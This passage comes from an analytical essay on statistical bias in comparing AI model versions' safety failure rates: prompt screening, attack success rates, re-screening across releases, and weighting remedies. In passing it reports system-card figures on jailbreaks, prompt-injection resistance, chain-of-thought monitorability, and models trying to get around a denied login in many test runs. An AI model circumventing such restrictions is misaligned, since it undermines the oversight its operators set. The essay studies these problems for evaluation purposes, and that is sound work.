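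They suggest checking the procedure by splitting the control group at random and running the full analysis on the two halves. A developer can do the same by comparing the older version with itself, using separate batches of answers and the same selection rule. Any consistent difference must come from the procedure. They warn that the check can fail if the treatment changes who gets selected but not the outcome, because comparing the control group with itself would not reproduce that change in selection.

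### Prompts without a population

Anyone can write new prompts, paraphrase old ones or have a model generate more. In the earlier pool of 1,000 fiction prompts and 1,000 code prompts, the older version failed on 30% of fiction and 10% of code, and the newer version failed on 10% of fiction and 30% of code, so both failed on 20% overall. If the developer adds 2,000 paraphrases of the fiction prompts, and each version fails on them at the same rate as on the originals, the older version's overall failure rate rises to 25% and the newer version's falls to 15%. Adding 2,000 paraphrases of the code prompts instead would swap those two rates.

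If w is the share of fiction prompts in the pool, the newer version's failure rate minus the older version's is

20 − 40w percentage points

which can be anything from +20 to −20. The choice of w could not change the sign if the newer version were better on both kinds of prompt. When each version is better at something, though, a pool average means nothing until someone states which mix it is supposed to represent.

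Standard statistical methods don't define the population that an evaluation's prompts represent. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population, which allows researchers to calculate a margin of error but doesn't specify what the population contains. That population can be hard to reconstruct in practice. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers often test only 40 to 159 prompts from a larger safety set, and in many cases document their choice poorly or not at all.

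### Current traffic, future traffic and attackers

A safety claim could be about what users ask now, what they will ask after the release, or what a determined attacker would send. This choice can change which version looks safer. In a hypothetical comparison, neither version fails on ordinary prompts. The older version fails on 10% of openly harmful requests and 20% of jailbreak attempts, while the newer one fails on 5% and 30%, respectively.

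| Target | Openly harmful requests | Jailbreak attempts | Older version fails | Newer version fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current traffic | 1% | 0.2% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| Future traffic | 1% | 0.8% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
| Determined attacker | 0% | 100% | 20% | 30% |

The newer version is safer in current traffic, but not if jailbreak attempts become more than half as common as openly harmful requests.

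Current traffic is the only one of these that a developer can sample at random, and public benchmarks are a poor substitute. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared prompts from two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Measured by shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

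Even a random sample of traffic is not independent of the versions being compared, because the older version influenced it. Long conversations contain that version's earlier replies, and users may have stopped asking for things it refused.

Traffic also drifts between versions because releasing a new model changes what people ask. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to image generators, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the newer DALL-E 3, and asked them to reproduce a target picture. People with the newer model wrote prompts 24% longer. The researchers then ran each group's prompts on both models and measured how closely the images matched the targets.

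| Prompts written by users of | Score on DALL-E 2 | Score on DALL-E 3 | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Baseline | +0.0084 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 | 0.0144 |

The newer model's lead was about 70% larger on prompts written by its own users. Replaying old traffic, as OpenAI does before a release, corresponds to the first row, and use after release corresponds to the bottom right corner. The experiment measured image quality in sessions of about 20 minutes, so it doesn't show whether new prompts would make a chatbot's failures more or less common. But it does show that even a perfect replay of old prompts can give a wrong estimate of how a new model will perform.

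An attacker is harder still to represent with a fixed list, because attackers adapt their prompts to what works. They would send different prompts to each version, so a fair comparison holds their skill and effort constant rather than the prompts. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Kaur also knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can easily check how closely a benchmark resembles them.

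### Near-duplicate prompts

Paraphrases can also make a sample look larger than it is. If a model fails on one version of a request, it will probably fail on close variants, so the variants add little information. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of paraphrases and ρ is the correlation within a family. Suppose a developer turns 20 requests into 500 prompts by writing 25 variants of each, so m is 25. The 500 prompts give about as much information as 147 independent prompts if ρ is 0.1, and about as much as 38 if ρ is 0.5.

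Real test sets show effects of this size. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. This made the questions equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counted each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every row separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

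The usual correction may not be enough when there are only a few families. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

For comparing two versions, the relevant correlation is between the differences, p1(x) − p0(x), not between failures. Families that are hard for both versions may add little clustering to the comparison, but a family in which safety training helped on every variant adds a lot.

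Removing duplicate prompts is sometimes wrong. If a thousand users copy the same jailbreak from a website, it belongs in a sample of traffic a thousand times. With the copies deleted, the evaluation measures how the versions handle distinct requests instead of how they handle the messages users send. However, the copies add little independent evidence about how the versions differ.

### When attack success rates are comparable

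In *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. They treat it like the survival rate in a trial, as an estimate of something beyond the cases observed. To specify what the rate estimates, researchers must define success, the distribution of harmful requests they are interested in, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources.

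Comparing two rates is meaningful if the quantities they estimate are comparable and the estimates are accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity.

Their main example of an incoherent comparison is a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 tries per request and counted as successful if any answer was harmful. The second had one try. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

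To show how much retries matter, researchers sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers was harmful. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

Because attackers can retry, an average failure rate may also not be enough to compare two versions. Suppose one version fails 2% of the time on every prompt, and another always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. Both fail 2% of the time on a single try. If an attacker can try each prompt 50 times, the first version fails at least once on 64% of prompts, while the second still fails on only 2%. Collecting repeated answers to each prompt would reveal this difference.

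Measurements can be wrong even when the quantities are comparable. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities and clearly would not for two. They considered the other seven borderline.

Grading errors can also differ between models. In an invented example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the grader correctly grades 80% of each model's answers. But it misses more harmful answers from the first model and wrongly flags more safe answers from the second, so it reports harmful answer rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

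Comparing two versions using the same prompts, number of tries and grader avoids many of these problems, but the comparison can still be incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built against the model under test, from transfer attacks, built against a different model. A jailbreak set built to defeat the older version is a direct attack on that version and a transfer attack on the newer one. The two failure rates therefore measure different things, even though the prompts are identical.

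### Claims about the benchmark itself

A developer could reply that it meant to estimate only how the versions perform on the benchmark. A claim that the newer version fails on fewer of these 200 prompts describes only those prompts, so it needs no target distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such descriptive statements. Because only the answers vary by chance, a developer can make such a statement as precise as it likes by collecting enough repeated answers.

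Such a claim can be useful. If the prompts are known failures, a developer needs to know how many the update has fixed, and rerunning the same prompts after every change can reveal when an old problem has returned. However, Chouldechova and colleagues note that if the benchmark gets into the newer version's training data, that version may pass because it has learned these particular prompts. The score would then measure its behaviour only on those prompts, not on the problems they were meant to test.

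Most readers also want to know how the models would behave on other prompts. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give sufficient conditions for extending a score to new cases of the same kind: the test cases are independent of the models, they are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Choosing prompts because the older version failed on them breaks the first condition. They note that weaker conditions can sometimes be enough, but this kind of dependence directly favours the newer version.

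The best evidence for the developer's reply comes from ImageNet, a test of image recognition. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also changed little on several other image collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet gives stronger evidence about which model is better than about how good any model is. A safety benchmark might likewise rank two versions correctly while exaggerating both failure rates.

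That may be true of some safety benchmarks, but ImageNet is a favourable case. Its creators did not choose pictures because a particular model had misclassified them, and the best error rate fell from 28% to under 4% in five years, so many of the gaps between models were large. The gaps between successive versions of a chatbot are often much smaller. Rankings did change when Phang and colleagues filtered language tests against a chosen model, and OpenAI's screened prompts were poor at predicting large changes in real use.

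Kaur defends benchmarks as evidence for specific, stated claims. If a model produces no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, its failure rate on prompts drawn in the same way is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Unless something links those prompts to real requests, the result sets no limit on the failure rate in real use, because the model might fail only on a kind of request that the benchmark almost never includes. Without such a link, a difference between versions on the benchmark also doesn't establish a difference in real use. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that several sound results do not automatically combine into a sound argument. A developer might show that the newer version does better on the benchmark, and separately that the benchmark's prompts resemble real requests, without showing that the improvement extends to the requests users send.

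## Screening again for every new version

A developer has much more freedom than the sponsor of a clinical trial, who normally tests an unchanging drug on patients chosen by rules written beforehand. Before each release, the developer can run its screen again on the latest version, move the threshold or replace the prompt pool. It can also train the next version on the prompts that the screen found and then test it on them again. Over several releases, these choices can make the model appear to improve steadily when it hasn't.

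### Rebuilt sets and frozen sets

Suppose a pool has 8,000 prompts and every version fails on 800 of them, or 10%. Each update fixes 400 of the previous version's failures and introduces 400 new ones on other prompts. Fixed failures never return. The table shows each version's failure rate on prompt sets built from different versions' failures.

| Set built from the failures of | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
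|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Version 2 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Version 3 | 25% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Version 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| No screen (whole pool) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A developer that rebuilds its prompt set after each release compares versions 1 and 2 on the first set, versions 2 and 3 on the second, and versions 3 and 4 on the third. Every release seems to cut the failure rate from 100% to 50%. A reader who multiplied these reductions would conclude that version 4 fails an eighth as often as version 1.

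A developer that freezes the first set reaches the same conclusion from the top row, where the failure rate falls from 100% to 50%, 25% and then 12.5%. The frozen set contains none of the new failures, although its unchanged prompts make the result look like better evidence. By version 4, it contains only 100 of that version's 800 failures.

The frozen set shows false progress even if old failures can return. Suppose each update fixes a failing prompt half the time and breaks a passing one 1 time in 18, which also keeps the pool's failure rate at 10%. The failure rate on the frozen set then falls from 100% to 50%, 27.8% and 17.9% over three updates, and eventually levels off at 10%, although the pool's rate hasn't changed.

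Running older versions on the newest prompt set would expose the problem. On the set built from version 3's failures, version 1 fails 25% of the time and version 2 fails 50%, so the models appear to get worse until version 3 and then suddenly improve. If the highest failure rate always belongs to whichever version supplied the prompts, the screening is the likely cause.

Comparing models that played no part in the screen also helps. Attackers built OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set to defeat earlier models. On its high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of attacks and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refused 85.8% and 73.8%. The attackers presumably targeted none of the three GPT-6 models, so the gaps between them are easier to interpret than the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

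### Training on the prompts that the screen found

Known failures are good training data, but training on them changes what a later test on the same prompts can show. Suppose the older version fails on 10% of ordinary prompts, and the screen can find only the half of these failures that are framed as fiction. The developer collects 800 of the failures the screen can find, trains the newer version on 400 and holds back the other 400. Training fixes 90% of the failures it reaches and creates no new ones.

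| What training taught the newer version | Failure rate on training prompts | Failure rate on held-back prompts | Failure rate on fresh random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same as the older version) | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| How to answer those 400 prompts | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| How to handle fiction | 10% | 10% | 5.5% |
| How to avoid failures of every kind | 10% | 10% | 1% |

After training, the failure rate on the training prompts is 10% whether the model has become ten times safer or has only learned 400 answers. Held-back prompts show whether it learned only those answers. But they come from the same screen, so they cannot show whether the model became safer on everything or only on fiction. The developer needs fresh random prompts to find that out, or at least prompts that this screen would have missed.

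OpenAI has acknowledged a limit of this kind in its two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), both tests used splits of the training data, so they did not show how well the model would resist new attacks. In figures OpenAI published in July 2026, resistance to attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The gain may be real, but this test can't show how far it extends to new attacks.

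Some outside evidence is available for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red in both training and testing, and the success rate of its indirect attacks fell from 3.77% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% with Astra, a drop of about 94%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for vulnerabilities, tried 1,810 attacks collected in early 2026. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a drop of about 69%.

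Part of Astra's improvement therefore seems to apply to attacks other than GPT-Red's. The difference between 94% and 69% doesn't measure how much of the improvement is specific to GPT-Red, because the two tests count success differently and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

A developer can also write a test after training has finished, so that the model can't have been trained on the test prompts. OpenAI did this with two of Astra's alignment tests. One measures whether a model respects warnings such as a denied login. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Training on those scenarios can't explain the gap. But a developer could still design such a test around the older version's known weaknesses.

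### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

Suppose a developer has already run both versions on 400 prompts that scored 0.7 or more on the screen, and can now choose the threshold.

| Threshold | Prompts kept | Older version fails | Newer version fails | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 30 (30%) | −10 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 56 (28%) | −2 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 80 (20%) | 86 (21.5%) | +1.5 |

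Every row is accurate for the prompts it covers. The developer can report a ten-point improvement by choosing a threshold of 0.9, while a critic with the same data could choose 0.7 and report a decline.

Being able to choose among thresholds favors the newer version even when the two versions are identical. With a single threshold set in advance, the newer version will look safer half the time, ignoring ties. If the developer can choose among thresholds that give nested sets of 100, 200 and 400 prompts, and failures are about equally common at all scores, the newer version will look safer on at least one set about 71% of the time.

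A developer can have good reasons to move a threshold, such as having too few failures left to measure. OpenAI hasn't published a threshold for its Production Benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has ever moved it.

Dropping a whole test after seeing the results has a similar effect. In April 2026, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.4 results on how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. GPT-5.4 had done substantially worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory. OpenAI read through examples and found that the monitor and the grader often disagreed about what counted as misbehaviour, so faults in the tests probably caused much of the decline. It said it would leave both tests out of future cards until it had fixed them.

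OpenAI gave specific reasons for dropping the tests and published the bad scores first, but the card describes no similar review of the tests on which GPT-5.4 had improved. If a developer looks for faults only in tests where a new model does badly, it will drop some flawed tests that count against the model and keep flawed tests that favour it. The average over the remaining tests will then be too favourable, even if every decision to drop a test was correct.

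### How OpenAI's tests have changed

OpenAI has changed its safety tests often enough that few of its published scores form a long series.

| System card | Changes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Published results on the saturated Standard set beside the harder Production Benchmarks, and announced that it would soon stop publishing the Standard results |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | Replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongReject with a harder one in which attackers adapt over several turns |
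| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Merged the harassment category into hate and renamed violence "gore" |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Dropped two saturated prompt-injection tests, and revised five alignment tests within three weeks of release |

OpenAI had a clear reason to replace the StrongReject test, since GPT-5 Thinking already passed at least 99.5% of its prompts in every category that OpenAI reported in August 2025. OpenAI ran three successive versions on the replacement and found a large gain from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Because OpenAI used the same test for all three, readers could compare them without using any earlier card.

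A new test can also change which version scores higher. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than GPT-5.2 at resisting injected instructions in function calls, the requests that a model sends to other software. In July it published results from another test, which used stronger attacks and covered search as well as function calls. GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7% of those attacks and GPT-5.2 resisted 56.8%. Both results may be right, since the tests contain different attacks.

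The change in the hate category is harder to explain. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the hate prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5.7%. In the July table, where the category is supposed to include harassment too, OpenAI lists GPT-5.5's failure rate as zero and GPT-5.4's as 5.7% again. GPT-5.5 went from 7.5 points worse than GPT-5.4 to 5.7 points better. Perhaps OpenAI stopped counting the translation requests that had caused most of the trouble in April, or tested a later snapshot of GPT-5.5.

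GPT-5.4's unchanged score is also strange. The model had failed on 21.0% of the harassment prompts, so merging the two categories should have raised its rate well above 5.7%, unless OpenAI removed nearly all the harassment prompts as duplicates. The July scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match April's to the last published digit in hate and four other categories. Models that answer partly at random would be unlikely to reproduce all 15 scores, so OpenAI probably carried them over instead of running the three models again. If so, the July table compares new measurements of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 with old measurements of their predecessors, possibly on different prompts.

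OpenAI's warnings have become stronger over the same period. In March 2026 it cautioned only that older models' scores might differ slightly from those published at launch. By July it was advising against comparisons between cards altogether. The blog post *GPT-5.6 The System Card* criticizes changes in method that it says make many of the July measurements incompatible with past cards.

Listing several older versions in one table partly corrects for this. In August 2026, OpenAI tested models in simulated conversations about self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the policy in 9.9% of its messages, three times the 3.3% rate of the version it was replacing, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. Three earlier versions in the table had rates between 14.8% and 18.4%, so the June version's rate was unusually low.

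OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm when it tried the new model online, and said it would investigate the disagreement. The June version's gain may have been partly specific to conversations like those in the test, though OpenAI does not suggest this.

### Changes at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google give similar warnings. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, notes that some older models' scores differ from those in earlier cards "due to routine evaluation updates". Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, says that its results are not directly comparable with those in previous Gemini cards because Google had refined its automated graders and updated its prompts.

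Google publishes many of these results as changes, such as +0.11% for safety in multiple languages and −0.33% for safety in describing images. As with the rebuilt sets, adding up these changes over several cards could give a wrong total for the models' progress, even if every card is accurate, because each change may come from a different test.

Anthropic updates some of its tests because they have become saturated. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* called the company's test of policy-breaking requests saturated when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78%. For the next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) reported using new, higher-difficulty assessments. Anthropic also updates tests as misuse changes. For Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it revised its tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats.

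For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake accounts. The new test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and it counts partial help towards a harmful goal as a failure. Because the scenarios and the grading criteria both changed, a difference from an older card's score could come from either change.

Updating the tests doesn't always make the newest model look safer. On single harmful requests, without the safety instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.94% for the older Fable 5.

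### What a developer should report when it screens again

A developer that never screened again would gradually stop finding new failures, as happens with the frozen set in the example with 8,000 prompts. OpenAI's work on Astra shows the same danger. OpenAI found no material regressions when it retried old jailbreaks on Astra with the model's safeguards in place. But when it searched for new techniques, it found further jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them.

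So re-screening is the right way to look for faults. To make the results useful for comparing versions too, the developer needs to report how many prompts it searched, how many failures it found, and which version's answers it used. In the example, the screen finds 800 failures among 8,000 prompts every time. Publishing that count would show that the failure rate across the pool had stayed at 10%, even though each new version scored 50% on its predecessor's failures.

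The counts are comparable only if the pool, the threshold, the grader and the amount of searching stay the same. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a specialized chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. For Astra, it estimates 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated attacks, and it had more efficient attackers by then. Even if OpenAI published the number of jailbreaks it found in each model, those numbers would be of little use for judging which was safer.

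When a developer changes a test, it should rerun older model versions on the revised test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs on one of OpenAI's alignment tests, and in 7.3% after OpenAI slightly revised the test in September 2026. A new model that scored 6% on the revised test would look worse than Sol if compared with Sol's original score, but better if compared with its revised one. OpenAI avoided this by publishing revised scores for both Sol and Astra, though it didn't specify what it had changed.

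Anthropic gave a fuller account when it changed a test in which an automated attacker tries to get hacking help from a model. It reported that it had isolated the test environment more tightly, removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven others, switched to a newer grading model, and used eight runs for every model. It then ran the test again on Fable 5.1 and three earlier models. Separate results for the seven added tasks would also have let readers check whether they favoured any of the four models.

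## Sampling designs that remove or bound the bias

Careful reporting helps readers spot a biased comparison, but a developer can prevent much of the bias when choosing the prompts. The remedies below fix different faults, and most leave at least one other unfixed.

### Fresh answers and split samples

The remedy that takes the least work is to set aside the answers used to select the prompts and have both versions answer those prompts again. In the earlier Beta example, this cuts the newer version's false lead from 75 points to 15, and the remaining lead is due entirely to the older version's weak spots.

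A developer that already has several answers to each prompt can use some for selection and others for measurement. Suppose the older version answers 10,000 prompts from the Beta pool twice. It fails at least once on about 1,600 of them, and its failure rate across both answers to those prompts is 62.5%. On a third try it would fail on only 36%. If the developer instead selects only the prompts whose first answer failed, it gets 1,000 prompts, and the second answers fail on about 400 of them. That 40% is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on new answers to those 1,000 prompts. The developer can also select on the second answers, measure on the first, and average the two results, a method called cross-fitting.

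OpenAI applies the idea in its monitorability tests, which measure how much a monitor can infer about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In an intervention-style test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect how the change influenced the model. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports using "cross-fit filtering" to make these estimates more robust to cases dominated by noise. The card doesn't describe the steps, but an invented example shows the problem.

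Suppose a hint has no effect on any of 1,000 questions, and the model gives the hinted answer half the time with or without it. A researcher runs each question five times with the hint and five times without, and keeps the questions where the hinted answer appears at least three more times with the hint than without. About 55 questions pass by chance, with an average apparent effect of 64 percentage points. A monitor that correctly found no influence would be marked wrong on all of them. If the researcher measured the effect on those questions again using separate runs, the average would be about zero.

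Cross-fitting alone does not make two models comparable. If evaluators use each model's own runs to choose its cases, they may score the models on different cases, as happens with flagged outputs.

Splitting the prompts instead of the answers corrects for the bias from choosing a threshold after seeing the results. When a developer could choose among three thresholds, one of two identical versions looked safer 71% of the time. If the developer chooses the threshold on a random half of the prompts and reports the result on the other half, the rate falls back to 50%.

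The bias from skipping this step is sometimes small. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used the best of three simple rules as a baseline, and chose it on the same data used to score it. The paper estimated, by repeatedly splitting the data in half, that this had inflated the baseline's score by 0.011 on average and 0.046 at most across seven datasets. A rule fixed in advance led to the same conclusions.

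### Screening with a third model

To stop favouring the newer version, a developer can select prompts that some other model failed. Let q(x) be that model's failure probability. A prompt's chance of selection on one recorded failure is proportional to q(x), so the expected difference on fresh answers is

Δ(screened) = Δ(pool) + [Cov(q, p1) − Cov(q, p0)] / average of q

Δ(pool) is the average difference over the whole pool, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two failure probabilities rise and fall together. The bias disappears if the third model's failures overlap equally with those of both versions.

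In the earlier pool of 1,000 prompts, both versions failed on 50 prompts, only the older version failed on another 50, and only the newer version failed on a further 50. Suppose a third model does the screening and fails on 40 of the first group, 30 of the second, 15 of the third, and 15 prompts that neither version failed on. Of these 100 prompts, the older version fails on 70 and the newer one on 55. The newer version falsely appears 15 points better, compared with 50 points when the older version does the screening.

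Some overlap in errors is likely whichever screening model the developer picks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against about 13% expected by chance. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. The study did not measure how often models fail on the same questions, but its results suggest choosing a screening model from outside the family being tested, because a closely related model could share more errors with one version than with the other.

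Using an outside model can also bias the comparison. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies, so a strong outside model might share more errors with the newer version and make it look worse. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a diverse group of models so that no single one bears most of the penalty. They note that this would cost more and still collect too many of the cases on which human annotators disagree.

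### Keeping either version's failures

Another option is to keep every prompt that at least one version failed, which treats the versions alike. In the same pool of 1,000, this gives 150 prompts. Each version fails on 100 of them, so they tie, as they should.

Screening prompts with both versions in the same way can still produce an unfair comparison when failures vary by chance. Suppose the older version always fails on 50 prompts and never on the rest, while the newer version fails a tenth of the time on 500 other prompts. If each version answers the whole pool once, each should fail about 50 times. The developer keeps the prompts that produced these failures, about 100 in total. On fresh answers to those prompts, the older version fails on 50 and the newer one on only about five. The newer version looks ten times safer because its failures are spread over many prompts, most of which did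 not enter the set.

In this case, the developer can get the correct failure rates from the recorded failures but not from fresh ones. The set contains every failure that either version produced in the full run, so dividing each version's count by 1,000 gives 5% for both. But a developer that can run and grade both versions on the whole pool doesn't need a screened set to compare them. The combined set is more useful for follow-up work, such as having experts examine each failure.

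### Counting each failure by its chance of selection

A developer that can't test the whole pool can still estimate what it would have found, as long as it draws some prompts from below the threshold at random. Let r(x) be the inclusion probability of prompt x, meaning its known chance of being drawn. Each failure then counts as 1/r(x) failures:

estimated failures in the pool = sum of 1/r(x) over the sampled prompts that the version failed

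This works because each prompt's expected contribution is the same as if the developer tested everything. A prompt that a version always fails adds 1/r(x) to the total with probability r(x) and otherwise adds nothing, so its expected contribution is r(x) × 1/r(x) = 1. If the older version fails on the prompt only some of the time, the expected contribution is p0(x). Adding these up over all the prompts gives the expected number of failures in the pool.

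Inverse-probability weighting works even if the developer built its screen from the older version's failures, because the screen affects only how often each prompt is drawn, and the weights correct for that. The measured answers must be newly generated rather than reused from the screening, and every prompt must have some chance of being drawn.

In the earlier pool of 100,000 prompts, suppose the developer draws 500 of the 1,000 high-score prompts and 9,900 of the 99,000 others.

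| Prompts | Drawn | Inclusion probability | Each failure counts as | Older version fails | Newer version fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 | 1/2 | 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Low score | 9,900 | 1/10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Estimate for the pool | | | | 200 + 100 = 300 | 100 + 300 = 400 |

The estimates are close to the expected totals of 299 and 397. The sample contains 110 failures by the older version and 80 by the newer one, so a developer who forgot to apply the weights would wrongly conclude that the newer version fails less often.

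### How many low-score prompts are enough

If a version fails on k of the m prompts drawn from a group, that group adds roughly

(1/r)² × k × (1 − k/m)

to the variance of the version's estimate. The standard error is the square root of the sum. It comes to 36 for the older version and 56 for the newer one, so the 95% intervals are 300 ± 71 and 400 ± 110. For the difference, the standard error is about 67, treating the two versions' results as independent, and the interval runs from 31 fewer failures to 231 more.

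The sample therefore leaves open which version is safer overall, but it does establish that the number of failures changed in both groups. The newer version has between 56 and 144 fewer failures among high-score prompts and between 76 and 324 more among low-score prompts. A developer should report both results, because the total alone could suggest that little changed.

If the developer drew only 990 low-score prompts, each failure among them would count as 100. We would expect about one such failure from the older version and three from the newer one. With those results, the estimates would still be 300 and 400, but the rough interval for the difference would run from −294 to +494. The newer version would wrongly look safer overall in about 32% of samples of this size, compared with 7% of samples of 9,900. To have an 80% chance of detecting the overall difference, the developer would need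 to test all 1,000 high-score prompts and about 40,000 low-score prompts.

Screening still reduces the number of prompts needed, from about 15,600 with a simple random sample to 10,400 for the same precision. The reduction is modest because three-quarters of the newer version's failures are below the threshold. A screen that caught nearly all of both versions' failures would reduce the number much further.

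Neyman allocation, a standard rule from survey statistics, divides the sample in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Here it would give about 770 high-score and 9,630 low-score prompts, which is barely more precise than a split of 500 and 9,900.

The developer can't know those standard deviations before testing, but can estimate them roughly from another model's answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, had a weaker model answer each question ten times. They sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers varied, then tested a stronger model on a sample from each group. They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the sample is divided among the groups, provided every group gets at least one question. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labelled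 questions than simple random sampling for the same precision.

Giving every question its own inclusion probability worked less well in the same study, where two such methods failed to beat simple random sampling. The weaker model was sometimes confident about questions on which the stronger one was unsure, so those questions had a small chance of selection and an enormous weight when drawn. In a safety test, if a developer gives a prompt a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, one unexpected failure on it counts as 1,000 failures. A few broad groups with a reasonable minimum sampling rate are therefore a better choice for safety tests than finely tuned probabilities.

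### When the weights are wrong

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, used weighting to correct for uneven sampling. The researchers had deliberately oversampled packages with scripts or rare kinds of flaw. In the raw sample, 38.7% of packages were vulnerable, but the weighted estimate was 27.3%. An automated detector found flaws in 26.1% of the full dataset, not counting uncertain cases. The researchers checked 50 of those cases and found that 22 were vulnerable, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher than 26.1%.

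Weighting can do much less when selection probabilities have to be estimated afterwards than when researchers set them in advance. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. Researchers often run these tests only on questions the model got right, which in one case raised the score by about 7 points compared with using all questions. Weighting by each question's chance of a right answer, estimated from its number of reasoning steps, removed 23% of the gap, or 34% with a more flexible estimate. The number of steps evidently did not capture most of the link between getting the answer right and the score.

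Grading errors also remain, and the weights magnify them. If a grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 safe answers to low-score prompts, those errors add about ten false failures per version to the sample and 100 to each estimate. If the grader makes this mistake twice as often on the newer version, the apparent difference between the versions doubles from 100 to 200.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating a grader's error rates separately for different groups of answers. In this example, people could also check all 40 low-score failures by hand. Finding the failures the grader missed would be harder, because people would have to check a sample of the answers that passed.

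### Bounds when nothing below the threshold was tested

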